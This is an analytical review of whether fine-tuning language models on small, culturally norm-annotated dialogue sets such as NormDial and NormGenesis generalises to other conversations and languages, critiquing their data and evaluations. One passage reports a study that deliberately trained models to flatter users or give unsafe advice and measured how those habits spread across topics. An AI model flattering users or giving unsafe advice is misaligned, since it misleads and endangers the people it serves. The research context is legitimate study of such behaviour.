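# Fine-tuning on small culturally annotated dialogue sets: does it carry over to other conversations and other languages?

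## What norm-annotated dialogues are and what fine-tuning on them is meant to do

A norm-annotated dialogue is a conversation in which turns are labelled as following a stated social norm, violating it, or being irrelevant to it. Researchers collect a thousand or so of these dialogues and use them to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples. They want the model to behave as people of a particular culture would expect, for instance when it apologises to a superior or responds to praise. Because so few dialogues cover very few of the situations in which people talk, the method's usefulness depends on whether the improvement carries over to conversations unlike the training data, and possibly to other languages.

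### Social norms in conversation

A social norm is a culture's shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation. In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) give the example that calling one's boss by first name is ordinary in Western workplaces and rare in Asian ones.

A speaker can answer a compliment by accepting it ("Thank you"), deflecting it ("It was just okay") or rejecting it ("No, I was terrible"). Jia (2026) reviews the research on Chinese speakers in *Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses*. In a 1993 study, the linguist Rong Chen asked Americans and Chinese people to write down how they would reply to a compliment. The Americans accepted it in 39.3% of their answers and the Chinese in 1.0%. Chen counted 95.7% of the Chinese answers as rejections, or 76.9% leaving out those that only explained something. The usual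 explanation is modesty, since agreeing with praise of oneself could sound conceited in China, whereas putting oneself down could damage one's image in the United States.

*Responding to compliments in Chinese* (Chen and Yang, 2010) repeated the exercise with younger students in the same city, Xi'an. By the figures Jia tabulates, acceptance had become the usual answer, at 62.6%, and rejection had fallen to 9.1%. In a study of natural talk in Beijing, speakers accepted 43.5% of compliments when two people were present, but only 17.6% when a third was listening. Jia's own survey, with data from 2019, had 512 students of English at Chinese universities rate one reply each. They rated acceptance the most appropriate (3.43 on a five-point scale, against 2.92 for deflecting and 2.81 for rejecting), but the advantage disappeared when the compliment was about the speaker's English. English majors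 don't represent China as a whole. Still, these results show that "the Chinese norm for compliments" is a simplification, and anyone who builds a dataset has to write down some such simplification as a rule.

### The making of NormDial

*NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of two-person dialogues in Chinese and English, covering Chinese and American norms. ChatGPT wrote the dialogues, and people checked samples or whole batches at each stage.

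Li and colleagues started with a set of expert descriptions from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data for research. The set covers ten categories of conversational norms: apology, compliment, condolence, criticism, greeting, leave-taking, persuasion, request, response to a compliment, and thanks. Each category came with five Chinese norms, which Li and colleagues gave to ChatGPT as examples and had it propose more. They then had it go through the Chinese norms one at a time and give the American equivalent or describe how American practice differed. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of the culture corrected the results and removed norms that were false, vague, in the wrong category or not specific to the culture, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. Under one of the Chinese norms for compliments, a junior person answers a senior one by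 mentioning their own shortcomings and promising to learn from their elders, while in the American counterpart the junior person expresses gratitude and accepts gracefully.

Dialogues generated from a norm alone are repetitive, so the next steps added variety. For each norm, ChatGPT listed ten short scenarios, each little more than a place and a relationship, such as a patient and doctors in a hospital. It then expanded each scenario into a situation with named people and a small plot, and wrote a dialogue in which someone followed or broke the norm. This produced 4,231 dialogues with 29,550 turns, about seven turns per dialogue.

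The American situations matched their norms less often than the Chinese ones. Three annotators judged whether each of 218 sampled situations really involved its norm. For the Chinese situations, the answer was yes for 98% of those in which someone followed the norm and 100% of those in which someone broke it, compared with 90% and 74% for the American situations. Li and colleagues removed situations that strayed from their norms before releasing the cleaned version.

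ChatGPT also labelled the turns, in a separate step. The prompt asked it to summarise the norm as an action, name the characters who perform it, and mark every turn as adhering, violating or not relevant, with a short reason. In one worked example, the norm lets a person of higher status criticise a subordinate bluntly. A basketball coach tells a player that his mistake lost the team the game, and that turn adheres to the norm. The player's admission that he was wrong is labelled "not relevant" because he is not the one criticising. The coach's later praise of his shooting is also "not relevant".

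To check ChatGPT's labels, two annotators corrected them in 200 dialogues per language, a total of 1,281 Chinese turns and 1,503 English turns. In the table below, precision is the share of ChatGPT's labels of a given kind that were correct. Recall is the share of turns of that kind that ChatGPT identified, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Label | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
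|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhered | Chinese | 78.4% | 84.3% | 0.81 |
| Adhered | English | 77.0% | 89.7% | 0.83 |
| Not relevant | Chinese | 94.4% | 80.7% | 0.87 |
| Not relevant | English | 95.9% | 68.6% | 0.80 |
| Violated | Chinese | 53.6% | 85.6% | 0.66 |
| Violated | English | 51.2% | 98.8% | 0.68 |

ChatGPT missed few violations, but nearly half of the turns it marked as violations were not violations. Many of them only led up to a rude remark that came later. This is a serious fault in data used to train a model to detect violations. A model trained to write dialogue learns mainly from the wording of the turns, so for that purpose the labels matter less than whether each dialogue as a whole shows the intended norm. By majority vote, annotators judged 92.5% of the sampled Chinese dialogues and 86.5% of the English ones to be on topic.

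Newer models label better, though the evidence comes from company guidelines rather than social norms. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, tested language models on customer-service dialogues in which the agent sometimes broke a guideline. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and the older GPT-4o caught 51% to 57%. These figures are lower than ChatGPT's recall on NormDial, but ChatGPT reached that recall by flagging far too much, and Yang and colleagues deliberately kept violations that an automatic judge had missed. GPT-5 labelled every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations.

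### NormGenesis and the repair of violations

*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) extended this method to Korean and to a new type of dialogue. It kept NormDial's ten categories and added empathy and respect. Each of the twelve categories has ten specific norms, called subnorms, in each language, which makes 120 each for English (meaning American practice), Chinese and Korean. Every subnorm has ten scenarios for each of three dialogue types, for a total of 1,200 dialogues per type and language and 10,800 overall.

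In an adherence dialogue, the speakers follow the norm, and in a violation dialogue, someone breaks it and does not repair the damage. In the third type, Violation-to-Resolution (V2R), a speaker breaks the norm, notices, and repairs the damage. Hong and colleagues introduced V2R because earlier collections mostly covered only whether a norm was followed, while much of social skill is recovering from mistakes.

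One of the English examples shows how a V2R dialogue is labelled. Alex, a student in a seminar, interrupts Dr. Patel with an opinion while still looking at a notebook. This turn is labelled "violation", with a second tag, "disagreement", for its function in the conversation. Dr. Patel calmly points out that she had not finished (adherence, criticism). Alex looks up and apologises (adherence, apology). She acknowledges Alex's enthusiasm but asks that everyone be allowed to finish a thought (suggestion), and Alex apologises again and invites her to continue. She thanks Alex, Alex promises to be more careful, and she resumes the discussion. Each label comes with a one-sentence justification, and stage directions, such as Alex sitting up straighter, are labelled "not relevant".

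A language model assigned these labels and experts verified them. The labels differ slightly in meaning from NormDial's. In NormDial, "adhered" applies only to the person whose conduct the norm governs, which is why the basketball player's replies are labelled "not relevant". In NormGenesis, Dr. Patel's turns count as adherence to a norm about how to apologise, although she has nothing to apologise for. The NormGenesis labels are also sometimes inconsistent. In one Chinese example, a manager closes the incident by saying, roughly, "good, let's carry on", and the label is "not relevant", but when a director says almost the same thing in another example, the label is "adherence".

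GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues. Its first drafts in Korean and Chinese had recurring faults, including wrong honorifics, sudden shifts between formal and casual speech, and characters who kept nodding or lowering their heads. Hong and colleagues addressed these faults before the dialogue stage. For each subnorm, an expert rewrote one scenario and situation by hand, and GPT-4.1 revised the other nine to match. The results were then scored to determine whether they needed another round, and items went through 1.2 rounds on average. On a five-point scale, with scores averaged over human and LLM raters, language quality rose from 3.59 to 4.91 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese. Fit with the norm had less room to improve, and rose from 4.58 to 4.91 in Korean and from 4.86 to 5.00 in Chinese. Because the refinement mostly improved the prose, a model trained on the refined dialogues could sound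 better without having learned much about norms.

The subnorms also reflect the order in which they were created. Hong and colleagues began with Korean, prompting a model with South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on values. For English and Chinese, they had a model adapt NormDial's norms to match the Korean ones in meaning and function while reflecting the target culture. Native speakers or cultural experts then checked all of them. ChatGPT had already derived the American norms from Chinese ones before they were adapted to match the Korean ones. The three languages can therefore be compared item by item, but the list of topics reflects what matters in Korea. One English subnorm on apology is that one need not bow to one's elders, which an American writing the rules from scratch would be unlikely to begin with. A Chinese subnorm is likewise that bowing is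 uncommon in everyday apologies. In a refined Chinese dialogue, however, an employee who arrives late gives his manager a slight bow, which the unrefined draft had expressly left out. One dialogue is not enough to show that Korean manners influenced the Chinese data, but a native reader should look for such cases.

The differences that Hong and colleagues report between languages need similar care. In the V2R dialogues, the most frequent order of repair was explanation, apology, compensation in English; apology, explanation, compensation in Chinese; and empathy, apology, explanation in Korean. Each order accounts for only about a third of the dialogues in its language. These orders also describe how GPT-4.1 writes when prompted with these norms and examples, and it would take recordings of real speakers to find out whether Americans, Chinese and Koreans make amends in the same way. The same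 doubt applies to the compliment norms. In NormGenesis, Chinese speakers deflect praise with a modest phrase, as they mostly did in Chen's 1993 data, but a model that learned this perfectly would still respond differently from many of the students whom Chen and Yang surveyed.

### What fine-tuning does with a small set

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the example texts more probable, usually by lowering the sum of −log p(token | preceding text) over the replies the model should learn to produce. This sum has no term for norms, so training shifts the model towards everything that distinguishes the examples from what it would have written before fine-tuning, whether that is deference to seniors, the length of the turns or phrases GPT-4.1 tends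 to use.

The sets are small mainly because having people write and label dialogues is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues asked native speakers to write dialogues for comparison, and the average writer needed more than an hour to produce twenty. Labelling real conversations turn by turn requires experts, and Yang and colleagues call the cost prohibitive. Using a language model to write the dialogues removes much of this expense, but someone who knows the culture still has to check them. Pujari and Goldwasser collected about 110,000 machine-written descriptions of norms and violations for some 23,000 Chinese conversations, and had to rely largely on automated verification. Adding more dialogues also becomes less useful once a set contains many variations on the same 120 subnorms. A small set may be enough anyway, because the untuned model already writes fluent Korean and its original training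 data included many apologies, so fine-tuning only needs to make some of its existing ways of talking more likely than others.

Fine-tuning is meant to teach the model a general habit, such as considering rank and relationship before choosing its words, rather than just to reproduce the examples. Hong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on about 1,200 adherence dialogues per language and having them continue conversations from other collections. A conversation is out-of-domain if it comes from a source, or is of a kind, that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

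Work on other habits makes the hope reasonable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models, including Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B, to give unsafe advice on one topic or to flatter the user on one topic, and then counted how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

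Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how much the behaviour changes on other topics as the model learns it on the training topic. Flattery rates were nearly equal on and off the training topic, so a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them almost as often about money or sport. Unsafe advice spread less. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, and the fifth had a slope of only 0.16. The relation also predicted the rate on other topics for models left out of the fit, very well for flattery (median R² of 0.94) and moderately well for unsafe advice (0.67).

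Flattery looks much the same everywhere, but social appropriateness is harder because the right conduct changes with the setting. In the compliment norms, it nearly reverses between American English and Chinese. In a study closer in form, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,400 examples from airline dialogues. The model then detected violations in healthcare and insurance dialogues better than leading general models did. However, it was given the relevant guidelines, it judged dialogues rather than taking part in them, and the same pipeline produced both the training and the test material.

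How far a habit spreads also depends on the framing of the training examples. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under fifteen different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared under other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before training, the more the new habit stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the same holds for social norms, which the study did not cover, dialogues framed as the talk of a Korean office worker might teach manners that appear only when the prompt sets up a Korean office. With a plain framing, the manners would spread further, including to conversations where they are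 inappropriate, such as an English one in which the model responds to a simple compliment by listing its own shortcomings.

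## The NormGenesis test on outside conversations

Hong and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model the opening of a conversation from another collection and had it write five more turns. A judge, either a language model or a native speaker, then compared different models' continuations of the same opening and picked the best. A model's preference rate is the share of comparisons it won, so two equally good models would both score about 50% against each other.

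### Training sets and models

The NormGenesis models learned only from adherence dialogues, in which people follow the norm, with 1,200 in each language. For comparison, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on adherence dialogues from NormDial (1,265 in English and 1,116 in Chinese) and, separately, on a random sample of 1,200 English dialogues from SODA. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published SODA, a collection of about 1.5 million dialogues, in 2023. A language model wrote the dialogues from short statements of social common sense, such as how people tend to feel after some event, rather than from a list of cultural norms. Fine-tuning on SODA therefore shows how much ordinary well-mannered dialogue helps without cultural rules.

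The sets contain similar numbers of dialogues, but the NormGenesis dialogues are longer. Its adherence dialogues average 10.6 turns in English and 10.7 in Chinese, while NormDial's average about seven. The NormGenesis models were therefore trained on around 12,700 English turns, compared with some 9,000 for the NormDial models. Many of the extra turns probably serve to end the conversation. In one English dialogue, a pupil bumps into his history teacher, apologises at once and explains that he should have been paying attention. Six more turns of reassurance, thanks and good wishes follow. A model trained on 1,200 dialogues like this can learn the long, warm ending as easily as the apology.

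The test used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-32B ("B" means billions of parameters). Newer models have since replaced all four. Hong and colleagues used the same training settings for all models within a language, but they do not give the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the fine-tuning method. They mention four A100 graphics cards and eight hours of computing. Adjusting every weight of a 32-billion-parameter model usually takes around 500 gigabytes of memory, and four A100s have at most 320, so they probably trained a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed.

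### The English and Chinese conversations

The English openings came from DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 everyday conversations between two people. The conversations were prepared for teaching English as a second language, according to *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022), and typical topics are the weather, work, family life and travel. A conversation has about eight turns of around 15 tokens each, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). *DailyDialog* (2017), which introduced the collection, also describes hand-made labels for the speakers' intentions and emotions, but the NormGenesis test doesn't use them. The paper contrasts its conversations with posts and replies from social networks such as Twitter and Weibo, which it calls "noisy, informal and different from real conversations".

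The Chinese openings came from that kind of material. *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset* (2020) introduced LCCC (Large-scale Cleaned Chinese Conversation), which began as 79 million conversations from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. The researchers started from accounts that follow news media and counted each chain of comments from a post to a final reply as one conversation. They then removed noise with fixed rules and classifiers. The base version has 6.8 million dialogues and the large version 12.0 million, according to *A Chit-Chats Enhanced Task-Oriented Dialogue Corpora for Fuse-Motive Conversation Systems* (2022). The large version also includes subtitles, online shopping conversations and forum gossip, and its filter is looser. Hong and colleagues do not say which version they used.

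Both collections are out-of-domain for models trained on scripted scenes about norms. But each language is tested on a different collection, and a language textbook and a comment thread call for different manners, so a difference between the English and Chinese results could come from the language or the collection.

It is also unclear how many of the openings involved a social norm. Many NormGenesis dialogues involve bosses, teachers or elders, whereas people replying to each other under a news post are often strangers with no known difference in rank. Two friends discussing the weather in DailyDialog are unlikely to break a norm. Hong and colleagues do not report selecting openings in which one of their twelve norm categories applied. If they sampled at random, many comparisons probably depended on which continuation read better.

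### The two prompts

All models received the same instruction to continue a conversation between humans for five more turns "naturally and coherently". The instruction didn't mention norms or a culture, which made the test usefully harder because a fine-tuned model had to follow cultural norms without a reminder.

In another respect the task was easier than real conversation, because the model wrote both speakers' turns. It could write an apology and then have the other speaker accept it graciously, as Jake's teacher does, whereas a chatbot has to respond to whatever a person says next. The test measures how well a model writes polite scenes, and a model that does this well could still respond badly to someone who stays angry.

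The judge read the opening and two continuations, A and B, and had to choose the one that was more "appropriate, natural, coherent, and socially norm-aligned", answering only "A" or "B". At least two of these four criteria, naturalness and coherence, have little to do with norms, so a continuation could win just by being better written. The prompt also doesn't specify a culture, which left the judge to decide which norms to apply.

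Hong and colleagues scored these qualities separately elsewhere in the study. When they had GPT-4o score the NormGenesis dialogues, they gave it the culture and the norm and asked it to rate only norm fit, from 1 (fully violated) to 5 (full adherence). They used a separate prompt to score naturalness. That norm scale would not have worked for DailyDialog openings, which come without a stated norm, but they could have asked a separate question about social appropriateness.

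### Preference rates from the LLM judge

The table shows how often the judge preferred the model trained on NormGenesis over the same model trained on NormDial or SODA.

| Model | Language | Preferred to NormDial version | Preferred to SODA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chinese | 75% | no Chinese data |
| LLaMA-3-8B | English | 65% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | English | 51% | 61% |
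| Qwen-2.5-14B | Chinese | 71% | no Chinese data |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | English | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Chinese | 79% | no Chinese data |

Hong and colleagues are inconsistent about who the judge was. In the text they call these results automatic and name GPT-4o as the model behind their automatic evaluations, but in their table caption they credit "annotators". The text is more likely to be right, because they go on to present native speakers' choices as a check on these figures, and the annotators they recruited were all native speakers of Korean or Chinese.

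All eleven rates are above 50%. The chance of eleven coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 2,048, but this comparison overstates the evidence because the eleven results share a judge, training sets and probably openings. NormGenesis seems to be the better training set by this judge's standards, though how much better depends on the language. In English, its advantage over NormDial ranges from clear (65%) to practically none (51% for Qwen-2.5-14B), and the two larger models gained less than the smallest. In Chinese, the same two Qwen models reached 71% and 79%.

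One explanation for the gap is the quality of the Chinese. The refinement step in NormGenesis mostly improved the prose of the Chinese material, and NormDial's Chinese, which ChatGPT wrote in 2023, had no such step. In English, the older model already wrote well, so there was less to improve. The pattern of rates would fit a judge that mostly rewarded better prose. It would also fit a real difference in manners that shows up more on Weibo than in textbook conversations, and the two explanations can't be separated using a single verdict on four criteria.

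The English results against SODA also give little sign that spelling out norms helped NormDial. Averaged over the four models, NormGenesis won 62% of English comparisons against a random sample of general social dialogue from SODA and 59% against NormDial, which is based on 134 American norms, so NormDial was only slightly harder to beat. Hong and colleagues did not compare NormDial and SODA directly, and the order differs between models. With LLaMA-3-8B, NormGenesis won less often against SODA (59%) than against NormDial (65%), while with both Qwen models it won more often against SODA.

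None of these eleven comparisons includes an untuned model. They rank training sets against each other, so a model could come first even if fine-tuning had made it worse. The study's only evidence that fine-tuning improved outside conversations comes from the native speakers, and it doesn't cover English, or the LLaMA and Qwen models in any language.

### Native speakers' choices in Korean and Chinese

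The native speakers judged only GPT-4o-mini's continuations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. In Korean, they preferred the version trained on NormGenesis in 68% of cases and the untuned version in 32%. The Korean comparison had no NormDial version because NormDial has no Korean dialogues. In Chinese, they preferred the NormGenesis version in 77% of cases, the NormDial version in 18% and the untuned version in 5%.

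The Chinese result can't be compared directly with the others because it involved three options, so a random choice would give each model 33%. If the odds between two continuations do not depend on the third, NormGenesis would beat NormDial in 77 of every 95 comparisons, or 81%, which is near the LLM judge's 75% for the same pair. NormGenesis would beat the untuned model 94% of the time, and NormDial would beat it 78% of the time. Under this assumption, even NormDial, the older and rougher training set, made GPT-4o-mini much better at continuing Chinese conversations.

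This is the study's strongest evidence that a thousand or so dialogues can improve a model's behaviour outside their subject matter, but it does not show that the norms were responsible. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini mainly to be an assistant, and any set of dialogues, with or without norms, might teach it to sound more like a person talking. A comparison with SODA could have tested this, but SODA has no Chinese part, and the English test did not include the untuned model.

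The untuned model did far better in Korean, where it won nearly a third of comparisons. Hong and colleagues note that it sometimes wrote short, direct responses, which some evaluators preferred when the situation called for a quick apology without much emotional build-up. They describe such cases as limited but give no count. The NormGenesis dialogues rarely keep apologies short. In one Korean dialogue, an employee called Minsu has presented wrong figures in a meeting. Over nine turns, he apologises to the company president twice and promises three times to be more careful, and the president thanks him for taking responsibility. A model that has learned this pattern may overdo small apologies.

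### Norm violations in ProsocialDialog

A separate test was meant to show the value of Violation-to-Resolution (V2R) dialogues. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-4o-mini on all of NormDial and another on an equally large subset of NormGenesis that included adherence, violation and V2R dialogues. Both models continued 100 openings that contained a norm violation, again with five turns. The openings came from ProsocialDialog, an English collection that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2022, in which one speaker says something harmful or unethical and the other responds constructively. Human judges, who did not know which model was which, preferred the NormGenesis model in 82% of cases and the NormDial model in 18%. According to Hong and colleagues, the judges consistently favoured the NormGenesis model's empathy, its fit with the context and the way it repaired violations.

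The difference is large, and well beyond chance if there was one choice per opening. Hong and colleagues credit it to the V2R dialogues, which is plausible because the test requires a model to continue a conversation after a violation, as V2R dialogues do. But the two training sets also differ in writer, refinement, length and range of norms. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini had already won 65% to 75% of comparisons against NormDial without any V2R dialogues.

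NormDial may also have been an unusually weak baseline here. In the main test, Hong and colleagues used only its adherence dialogues, but this time they included those in which someone breaks a norm and nobody makes amends. Going by the numbers above, these make up about 1,850 of NormDial's 4,231 dialogues, so a model trained on it learns to write rudeness without repair from over two fifths of its examples. A NormGenesis subset of the same size without V2R dialogues would have been a fairer comparison, but Hong and colleagues do not report one.

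It is also unclear who judged these continuations. ProsocialDialog is in English, but of the six graduate students Hong and colleagues recruited, four were native speakers of Korean and two of Chinese. Either these students judged conversations in a second language, someone translated the openings, or other people did the judging.

### The Malay and Urdu pilot

Hong and colleagues present a pilot in Malay and Urdu as early evidence that their framework generalises to other languages. They applied the refinement step, without any fine-tuning, to scenarios and situations in the two languages and compared scores before and after on a five-point scale.

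| Language | GPT-4o's rating, before → after | Human rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.62 → 4.83 | 2.67 → 4.33 |
| Urdu | 3.22 → 4.78 | 3.17 → 4.22 |

The scores rose in both languages, so the method for preparing training data may well work beyond English, Chinese and Korean. The pilot does not show whether a model trained on such data would behave better in Malay or Urdu conversations.

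The pilot's human evaluation also looks very small. Hong and colleagues do not say who the Malay and Urdu raters were or how many texts they read. In the main refinement test, texts received scores on two criteria before refinement and three after, because only a refined text can be checked against its original meaning. Three ratings per criterion would give six scores before refinement and nine after, and all four human averages in the pilot are exactly what six and nine whole-number scores can produce (16/6, 39/9, 19/6 and 38/9). Larger numbers of ratings could produce the same averages, but it would be surprising if all four matched by coincidence.

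### The conclusion and the missing details

Hong and colleagues conclude that models trained on their dataset "generalize better across languages and domains" and write more appropriate responses. They also caution that judgements of appropriateness are subjective and culturally biased, that norms change over time, and that the models' behaviour may not carry over to cultures outside the dataset.

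The NormGenesis results support a limited version of the claim that fine-tuning carries over to other kinds of conversation. NormGenesis beat the other training sets on two very different dialogue collections, though on one the margin was very small, and native speakers preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to the untuned one. The advantage appeared in English, Chinese and Korean, but this doesn't show that training in one language carries over to another, because the model had apparently trained on dialogues in the language of each test.

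Several details that would help a reader to weigh the preference rates are missing, both from the preprint and from the version that Hong and colleagues published in the proceedings of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology:

- They do not give the number of comparisons behind any of the LLM judge's rates. The percentages would fit 100 openings per test, but they would also fit many other numbers after rounding.
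- They do not say whether the NormGenesis continuation appeared as A, as B or in random order, or whether the judge saw each pair both ways round. A judge that leans towards one position could shift every rate in the table.
- The LLM judge could not declare a tie. The native speakers' choices add up to 100%, so they either had no such option or Hong and colleagues divided the ties somehow.
- They do not name the source of the Korean openings. DailyDialog is in English and LCCC in Chinese.

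The missing source for the Korean openings matters most for the question of transfer. The 68% applies to out-of-domain conversations if the openings came from an outside collection, but if they came from unused NormGenesis scenarios, it shows only that the model learned what it was taught. The remark that evaluators preferred quick apologies suggests that at least some openings, in one of the languages, called for an apology. Apologies are a NormGenesis category, but they are also common in ordinary conversations, so the remark doesn't settle where the openings came from.

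The number of human judgements is also uncertain. Hong and colleagues write that they sampled 100 dialogues per type for each evaluation, but this appears in a passage about ratings on a scale, and it is unclear whether it covers the preference tests. Even the 100 is doubtful, because all 36 average human scores they report for the quality of the Korean and Chinese dialogues are multiples of an eighth, such as 4.625 or 1.375. This always happens with averages of eight ratings and would almost never happen with averages of several hundred. Perhaps each rater gave a few overall scores for a whole batch. If the preference tests were equally small, a figure such as 68% would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

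The code that Hong and colleagues released does not seem to fill these gaps. Its guide lists scripts for generating, refining and labelling dialogues, and for scoring the quality of dialogues and refinements, but none for fine-tuning or for the A/B test. The software packages it lists for installation can send requests to OpenAI's models and handle tables of data, but cannot train a LLaMA or Qwen model.

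The paper won a highlight award at EMNLP, but a search by title finds no replication of the test and no later study that uses the dataset, though a search through citations might. A replication would be fairly easy to set up because the NormGenesis dialogues, DailyDialog and LCCC are all public, and the paper's appendix contains both prompts. Replicators would have to choose new training settings and find Korean conversations from outside NormGenesis. They could also add the untuned model to the English test with little extra work.

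## Choosing test conversations: new topic, new language or new culture

Hong and colleagues conclude that their models generalise across languages and domains, which could mean several things, each requiring different test conversations. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers that test how language models generalise and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like. Their categories include generalisation to new tasks, languages and domains. They acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition, but it roughly means a collection of texts with its own topics or style.

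Work on social norms needs finer distinctions. Suppose a model has learned from Korean dialogues in which employees apologise to their managers for being late. The table lists what could be new in a test conversation.

| What is new | Example | Tested in NormGenesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | An employee apologises for losing a key | Yes, along with the source |
| Source or register | Strangers apologise under a news post | Yes, in English and Chinese |
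| Task | A user asks the model how to apologise to a manager | No |
| Language | Two Koreans have the same conversation in English | No |
| Culture | The same conversation, in Korean, at an American company | No |
| Norm | The manager pays a compliment, and no training dialogue contained one | Not deliberately |

Language and culture have separate rows because they don't always change together. The English norms in NormGenesis are American, so a British conversation would test a new culture in a familiar language. "Chinese" also covers more than one culture. In studies that Jia reviews, people in Hong Kong viewed someone who rejected a compliment more favorably than British people did, but people in mainland China did not.

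Testing whether fine-tuning carries over to a new norm would mean leaving that norm out of the training data, for example by training on the other eleven NormGenesis categories and testing on condolences. The NormGenesis models were trained on examples from all twelve.

### The grid of training and test languages

A grid with one row for each training language and one column for each test language makes a claim about languages easy to check. This is the grid for the main NormGenesis test:

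| Fine-tuned on | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese | Tested in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DailyDialog | – | – |
| Chinese | – | LCCC | – |
| Korean | – | – | Source not named |

Hong and colleagues report tests only in the language of the training dialogues, so their results can't show whether dialogues in one language improve a model's behaviour in another. They don't explicitly say that they trained a separate model for each language, but even if they trained a single model on all three, they tested it only in languages it had trained on.

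The ProsocialDialog test is harder to classify. Its NormGenesis training set had 4,231 dialogues, as many as all of NormDial. NormGenesis has only 3,600 dialogues per language, so the set must include at least two languages. English was probably one of them, since the test is in English, and if so, this result doesn't fill an empty cell either.

To test transfer to a new language, researchers usually fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled examples in one language, often English, and test it in another without further training. Hupkes and colleagues cite an early case in which Multilingual BERT, a Google model from 2018, transferred what it had learned in English to languages with other scripts, but did worse where the word order differed, as in Japanese, which has much the same word order as Korean. Current models are far more capable and may not have this weakness, but this case is a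 reason to test each pair of languages separately.

The results in one column can be combined into a measure of how much carries over. Let S be a model's score for social appropriateness in Korean:

carry-over = (S of English-trained model − S of untuned model) ÷ (S of Korean-trained model − S of untuned model)

A carry-over of 1 means English dialogues helped as much as Korean ones, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they did harm. The Korean-trained NormGenesis model won 68% of the time against the untuned model, which is 18 points above an even split. If an English-trained model won 59% of the time against the untuned model, the carry-over would be 9 ÷ 18, or one half. The ratio becomes unreliable when the Korean-trained model is barely better than the untuned one, because the divisor is then close to zero.

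### When the right answer changes

Carry-over can be negative because a new setting can change what counts as a good reply. Let x be the conversation so far, including who is talking to whom, and y an appropriate next turn. The probability of seeing the two together is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes which conversations occur and p(y | x) which replies are appropriate in them. In a covariate shift, the conversations change and the right answers stay the same:

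p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

In a concept shift, the same conversation has a different right answer:

p_test(x) = p_train(x), but p_test(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x)

Hupkes and colleagues call the second case "label shift" and a change in both parts "full shift". Authors use these terms differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), for instance, uses "label shift" to mean a change in how common each answer is overall.

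Changing the reason for an apology from a late arrival to a lost key is a covariate shift, since the employee should still apologise promptly. Compliments can produce a concept shift, because the right reply to the same compliment can differ between cultures. If a colleague says, "Your presentation was excellent," the American norm in NormGenesis is to accept graciously and confidently, perhaps with "Thank you, I'm glad it went well," while the Chinese norm is to show humility with a phrase such as *bùgǎndāng*, roughly "I don't deserve it".

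In an invented example that treats both norms as strict rules, an untuned model gives the modest reply 40% of the time in Chinese, where it is right, and 10% of the time in English, where it is wrong. The model is therefore right 40% of the time in Chinese and 90% of the time in English. Fine-tuning on Chinese dialogues raises the share of modest replies in Chinese to 90%, a gain of 50 points. If half of that gain carries over to English, the model gives the modest reply 35% of the time there, and its accuracy falls to 65%. If further training raises the Chinese share to 100% and half of the gain still carries over, accuracy in English falls to 60%, so the model does worse by the American norm as it learns the Chinese one.

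People also make the mistake of carrying their habits into another language. Jia cites two studies in which Chinese learners of English, especially less proficient ones, rejected more compliments even when replying in English.

Actual norms are looser than these rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this by treating the answer to each input as a draw from a probability distribution, with a single fixed answer as a special case. Replies to compliments fit this description, and the distribution can change within one city. A model that accepted compliments as often as the Chinese participants in Chen's 1993 study would be 38 percentage points below the Americans in that study and 62 points below the students Chen and Yang later surveyed in Xi'an. By this measure, a norm can differ more from a later norm in the same city than from a foreign one.

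One remedy is to state the setting in the input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Once the input names the product, the two cases no longer contradict each other. Similarly, a model can learn to deflect compliments in a Chinese office and accept them in an American one if something in the conversation shows which office it is in. The language of the conversation is an obvious clue, but it would mislead a model about an English-speaking office in Shanghai.

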